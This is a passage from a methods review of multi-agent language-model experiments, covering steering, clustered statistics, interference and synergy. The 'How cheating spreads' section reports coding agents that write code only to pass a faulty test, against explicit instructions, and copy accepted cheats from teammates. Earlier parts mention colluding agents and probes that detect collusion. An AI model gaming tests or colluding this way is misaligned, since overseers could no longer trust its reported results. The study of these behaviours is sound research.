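| Study | Steered agents | Other agents | Outcome measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chojnacki | One | Scripted | The steered agent's next move |
| Sun and Zhang | One | Described in the prompt | The steered agent's words and choices |
| Fan and colleagues | 40, each acting alone | None, or a fixed offer | Each steered agent's choice |
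| Yang and colleagues | Three of six, or two of five | Live | Steered roles for overstepping, the team for quality, time and tokens |
| Yap | One | None; prepared tool responses | The steered agent's actions |
| Ong and colleagues | One model in chat | None | The steered model's responses |
| Pinto | One | None; placeholder tools | The steered agent's responses |

Mohsin and Rahman also intervened in live groups, erasing the collusion direction only in the colluders. None of these studies reports varying the share of steered agents in a larger population. The team experiments steered the same roles throughout, so they can't show whether steering one agent would have been enough or whether steering a fourth would have added anything.

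Researchers have varied the mix of agents by other means. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) used games in which ten agents, running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, contributed to a shared pool, and none, one or two of them were "anchor" agents. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) used prompts to create populations that were all altruistic, all selfish or half of each, and that drew on a common resource. Altruistic populations did best when the resource was scarce. When it was plentiful, populations running on smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, because the altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved. Making every agent more altruistic, by prompting or steering, could therefore leave some groups worse off.

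## When does a finding about agents hold for the population?

Most steering experiments measured only the steered agent, so they can't show what would happen to a whole group. Measuring more agents helps, but readings from agents in the same group aren't independent, and a change to one agent may alter the others. Even an accurate account of how each agent responds may not predict what the group will do.

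### How much evidence is in 1,600 messages?

Suppose a study runs 100 episodes in which four agents each write one message in each of four rounds. This produces 1,600 messages, but the 16 messages in an episode concern the same case and respond to one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. For n messages, with m in each episode, it gives an effective sample size of

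n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two messages from the same episode. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 5.5 and the 1,600 messages are worth about 291 independent ones. Doubling the number of rounds would raise this only to 311, and no number of rounds could raise it above 333. Doubling the number of episodes would raise it to 582.

The formula applies to averages over episodes, such as the share of messages that favour one option. If a study compares colluders with honest agents in the same episodes, anything that raises all the scores in an episode cancels out, and shared variation can make the comparison more precise. So the right correction depends on the claim as well as the data.

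Correlations between language models' outputs can be much higher than 0.3. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models graded the same items ten times. The grades for an item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten grades were equivalent to between one and two independent ones.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how diverse the answers were when up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated exam questions. On their scale, 30 copies split evenly between two answers count as two agents. After debating, 30 copies counted as about 1.2 agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, copies that only reconsidered their own answers counted as about six agents, so reading one another's answers reduced diversity there. On one multiple-choice set, agreement was already 0.97 before the debate, which left little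 for the debate to change.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* reports much weaker correlations. Groups of eight copies of a Qwen3 model discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. The within-group correlation in how much their answers changed ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the highest value, eight agents provide about as much statistical information as four independent ones.

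The paper's title is based mainly on a different result. Agents that talked to one another changed their answers by 0.92 points more, summed over five traits, than agents that had the same instructions but did not talk. But a change in the average doesn't make agents dependent on one another, since they could all change in the same way independently. Agents that wrote alone for as long showed about three quarters of this extra change, and the remainder was not clearly different from zero. Treating each group as one case is still safer, because its members read and answered one another.

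Dependence between messages can also inflate a probe's test score. If messages from one episode appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score well by using features specific to that episode. For example, if the only training episode about a hospital budget involves collusion, the probe may learn to associate hospital budgets with collusion and so classify the episode's test messages correctly. Assigning each episode entirely to either the training or the test data prevents this.

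Splitting by episode isn't enough when episodes reuse scenarios. Mohsin and Rahman ran each of their 50 committee scenarios many times and matched episodes of different types on group size, names and speaking order. A split by episode could therefore put very similar episodes in both the training and test sets, which is why their tests used new scenarios. Repeated scenarios also reduce the effective sample size. Their 1,000 collusion attempts average 20 per scenario, so a correlation of 0.05 between attempts at the same scenario would make them equivalent to about 513 independent attempts.

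Uncertainty estimates should use the same grouping. To put an interval around an AUROC, a researcher can draw 100 episodes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the AUROC using every message from each episode drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If scenarios recur across episodes, the researcher should draw whole scenarios instead. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters this way.

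The correction for clustering can be small or large. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares models' research ideas, resampling 200 sets of related comparisons instead of 1,200 single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of models unchanged. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clusters roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage, which means nine questions carried about as much information as one independent question.

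These methods still need enough episodes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals for clustered data can fail when data are scarce. With three episodes in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to assign the condition labels, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10, no matter how many messages the agents write.

### When changing one agent changes the others

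Researchers usually assume that treating one unit in an experiment does not affect the others. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) calls violations of this assumption interference. For example, vaccinating one person may protect an unvaccinated neighbour. Steering an agent causes interference whenever it changes a message that another agent reads.

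In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran worked out a standard way to handle this. They assume partial interference, where units can affect others in their own group but not those in other groups. They then distinguish four effects, as *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* explains.

In an invented example, groups of five agents play a cooperation game. Without steering, each agent cooperates with probability 0.40. When a researcher steers one agent in each group, that agent's probability rises to 0.70 and the other four agents' probabilities each rise to 0.50.

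| Effect | Comparison | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Steered and unsteered agents in groups with steering | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Spillover, or indirect | Unsteered agents in groups with and without steering | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
| Total | Steered agents and agents in groups without steering | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Overall | All agents in groups with and without steering | 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14 |

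The group's average rises by 0.14. In everyday terms, 0.06 of this is direct, from the steered agent's own rise (0.30 ÷ 5), and 0.08 is spillover, from the other four agents (4 × 0.10 ÷ 5). But under the table's definitions, the steered agent's rise of 0.30 is a total effect, so it may include a reaction to partners who had become more cooperative.

Comparing agents only within steered groups can be misleading. Suppose the other agents exploit the steered one and their own cooperation falls to 0.30. The direct effect is then 0.40, twice as large as before, but the group's average has fallen from 0.40 to 0.38. A researcher who used the unsteered groupmates as the control would report a large increase in cooperation and miss the fall in the group's average.

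Researchers can fix this by randomising whole groups, so that some contain no steered agents. To measure how the effect depends on the number of steered agents, they can first assign each group a number, say zero, one, three or five, and then choose at random which agents to steer. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes such two-stage trials for vaccines. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that used this approach, assigning each village a share of households to treat and then choosing the households.

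Varying the share of agents steered matters because spillover to the others may not grow steadily with it. In the peer pressure experiments, when peers' opinions appeared in the user's message, three wrong peers out of four had much less effect than four. A study that steers one agent in five could find no spillover even if steering three would shift the whole group.

These trials are easier to run with simulated agents than with people. A researcher can start many groups from identical contexts and keep them from sharing memory or files, so that partial interference holds by design. In a large network, though, there may be no separate groups to compare. For this case, Aronow and Samii define an exposure mapping, a rule for which treatments matter to each unit. With five agents, there are 32 ways to choose which ones to steer, but only ten kinds of exposure if all that matters to an agent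 is its own treatment and the number of steered partners. The rule is an assumption, and the estimates can be wrong if, for example, it also matters which partner the researcher steers.

To separate steering's direct effect on an agent from the effect of its partners' reactions, a researcher can replay an episode with frozen partners, so that the steered agent reads the replies its partners gave in an unsteered run. Suppose steering raises the agent's probability of cooperating from 0.40 to 0.70 with live partners, but only to 0.62 in the replay. Steering alone then accounts for 0.22 of the rise, and the partners' changed behaviour for the other 0.08. But frozen partners can't show spillover, and the replay becomes artificial after a few turns because the recorded replies answer messages that the steered agent no longer sends.

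### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used both live teams and frozen records in 17 preregistered experiments on coding agents. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the test, or cheat.

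When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in live teams could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of these agents, 94% cheated when the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Vaid then planted records that were identical except for the presence of a cheat, which gives better evidence of a causal effect. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

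A modest rate of individual cheating can have large effects when agents share a record. Suppose each agent independently cheats with probability 0.07 in the first round, and everyone copies any cheat they see. The chance that at least one agent cheats in that round is 25% in a team of four (1 − 0.93⁴) and 69% in a team of 16, although testing the agents individually would give a rate of 7% for both teams. In this simple case, a researcher can work out the collective outcome from the individual responses, but must also know who reads whose work.

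Vaid tested a more complicated arrangement in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

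These network results are weaker evidence of contagion than the planted records. Vaid did not randomly assign which live agents would have cheating neighbours, and neighbours working on the same problem share the same temptation to cheat. In the first round, at most six live agents in each network of 191 (about 3%) could have seen the planted cheat, but 11% cheated. Seeing honest code fail may explain some of this, because in a separate experiment it raised cheating from 0% to 14% without any cheat to copy. In the networks that worked on a different problem, no live agent ever cheated.

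The paper reports 20,111 agents, but it counts an agent again in each round. The networks contribute 9,167 to this total from only 2,292 live agents. Claims about how far cheating spreads through a network are based on 12 cases. Vaid therefore says that the design had little statistical power to compare networks of different shapes, in which 26% and 34% of agents cheated.

The study is almost entirely behavioural, and Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may seem to give permission, or it may show the agent a method that works. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the same cheat from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But the 68% who still copied it suggest that the method matters too.

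Vaid also made one internal measurement, using a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that detects statements that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The 95% intervals overlap considerably, and the probe may respond to the word "accepted" without the model treating it as permission. A better test would erase the probe direction while agents read the record. If the agents then copied the cheat less often but could still write it when told to, that would favour the permission explanation. In a live network, researchers could also check whether an agent's probe score rises before it cheats.

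### When individual responses don't predict the outcome

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, studied a simpler population and found its behaviour harder to predict. Seventeen agents each occupied a position on a circle. In each of 100 steps, every agent read a description of where the others were relative to it, and chose to advance, stay or move back. Its position x then changed according to

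x(t + 1) = x(t) + ω + K f(t)

where f is 1, 0 or −1 for the three choices, ω is a small drift that differs between agents, and K sets how far a choice moves an agent. Nobody told the agents to gather in one place. Ezaki and colleagues measured alignment on a scale from 0, when positions are evenly spread, to 1, when they coincide.

The same positions were described either by a summary of six numbers or by one of two histograms, which divided the circle into 24 bins labelled by their centres or their boundaries. With gpt-5.4-mini, the summary led to alignment of at least 0.9 in all 12 runs with positive K, and the histograms never did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger K, both histograms led to alignment in all six runs, and the summary did in none.

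Ezaki and colleagues collected 507,112 valid responses, but their main comparisons treat the starting arrangements as the independent cases, and there are six of these for each value of K. With six cases, the smallest p-value their test could give was 0.031, and every comparison of GPT's summary with a histogram reached it. The effect of format is clear at this scale, but it may not hold for larger populations or other prompts.

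To study individual responses, the researchers froze 48 states from the GPT runs and showed each one in every format. They measured the difference between two sets of choices on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). For GPT, the average difference between formats was 0.344, compared with 0.092 when they repeated the same format. Even between the two histograms, which contained the same numbers for the same bins, choices differed by 0.290.

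Individual agents' responses were still not enough to explain how the populations behaved. The researchers moved a cluster of peers around an agent and recorded how its choice changed. Claude's responses to the summary had a strong component towards the cluster, which might be expected to make agents gather, but its populations did not align. The response curve also leaned to one side, which may partly explain the result, but the researchers have not shown this.

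Each choice changes what all the agents see next, so a population can reach states that no single-agent test covered. When the researchers trained simple models to imitate the agents' choices, the models predicted choices on new test inputs well. For the histogram formats, however, the live populations had visited states unlike the training data, so the researchers did not use those models to predict new runs. A stronger test of any account of individual agents would generate whole episodes from it and compare them with real ones.

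Internal measurements could show where the formats begin to have different effects. A probe on the histogram run could test whether the model's activations encode the fact that most peers are ahead of it. If they do, the difference arises later, when the model chooses a move. Because each frozen state appears in every format, an experimenter could also patch activations from the summary run into the histogram run and see whether the choice changes.

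This would require an open model, because the study used closed ones. The probe would also have to work across formats, because changing the format of the web agent's action list made its probe much less accurate. The researcher would then need to make the same edit in every agent and let the population run, since an edit that corrects one choice might not produce alignment.

### Does a group have properties beyond its members?

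In a system whose agents communicate only in text, there seems to be no room for anything extra at the group level. The agents' weights, their contexts, any shared files and the random draws that select tokens fix everything that happens next. A group variable V, such as average cooperation, is calculated from the complete state S of the system, so it can't add information to that state:

I(V_t; S_{t+1} | S_t) = 0

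Here, I is the information V provides about the next state when S is known. On this view, a "group goal" is shorthand for what the agents have read and what they will do in response.

Nobody predicts a group from its complete state, which includes thousands of tokens for each agent. A short group-level description may predict better than any practical description of the individuals. For example, Simhi and colleagues found that agreement readings were noisy in single conversations but more regular when pooled. A group-level description can be useful for prediction even if the agents' complete states determine the outcome.

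A group can also carry information that none of its members carries alone, which information theorists call synergy. Suppose a task succeeds only if exactly one of two agents volunteers, and each volunteers independently with probability one half. Knowing one agent's choice provides 0 bits of information about success, while knowing both provides 1 bit.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose using synergy to decide when to call a group's behaviour emergent. For two agents with states X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, they divide the information into four parts:

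I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent. In their proposal, a system is emergent only if it has synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task. This doesn't conflict with the argument from complete states, because a whole with synergy predicts more than its parts do separately, but no more than all the parts taken together.

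Researchers can measure the information from each agent alone and from both together, but this gives only three equations for the four unknown parts. They therefore need a separate definition of redundancy, and several competing ones exist. Riedl and Rosas accept that the result also depends on the choice of parts, outcome and timescale. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers studying larger groups analyze pairs or use a summary score.

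### Measuring synergy in a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react to this feedback in the same way, the total keeps overshooting the target, so they do better by taking different roles.

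Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, one added a persona for each agent, and one added both personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One measure compares how well the group's error V predicts its own next value with how well the agents' guesses X_k predict it separately:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

A positive score suggests synergy. Redundancy lowers it, because the sum counts shared information once for each agent. If ten identical agents each provide the same 1 bit that V provides, S is 1 − 10 = −9.

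But a positive score need not mean that agents coordinate. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and their total stays the same in the next round. The total provides 1.5 bits about its next value and each agent's choice provides 0.5 bits, so S is 0.5. This positive score comes only from adding the choices together, and the group error in Riedl's game is also a sum. Information estimates also tend to be too high when a game has few rounds.

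The comparison with shuffled data therefore matters more than the sign of the score. One of Riedl's shuffles breaks the link between agents and their guesses, to test whether stable roles matter. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which keeps each agent's own pattern but disrupts its coordination with the rest. Riedl also recorded guesses only as high or low, to limit the bias in short games, and removed trends over time. Riedl then compared results with a baseline that had no synergy between agents.

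When tested individually, only about 3.5% of groups differed from the shuffled data at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups, the result was highly significant. This could reflect a small effect in many groups, but a small mismatch between the real and shuffled data would also add up over 600 groups. The corrected scores were above zero for all three prompts, most clearly with the plain rules and least clearly with the instruction to think about others (p = 0.02).

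That instruction had a clearer effect on a different measure. The guesses of three agents taken together predicted the group's next error with that instruction, but not with the other prompts. Riedl concludes that the instruction turns a collection of agents into an integrated group. However, the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so there is no sign of coordination that requires more than two agents. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Groups with both high synergy and high redundancy succeeded more often (p = 0.014), but Riedl did not assign these levels at random, and all the results come from one game.

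Internal measurements could replace the guesses in this analysis. For example, a researcher could score each agent with a probe, then test on new groups whether adding a group-level summary to the individual scores improves predictions. An intervention would be more informative. The researcher could steer agents so that several groups had the same average score, with similar scores for all agents in some groups and one agent scoring far above the rest in others. If the groups then behaved alike, the average would describe them adequately for that outcome. If they didn't, a prediction would also need to include which agents had the high scores.
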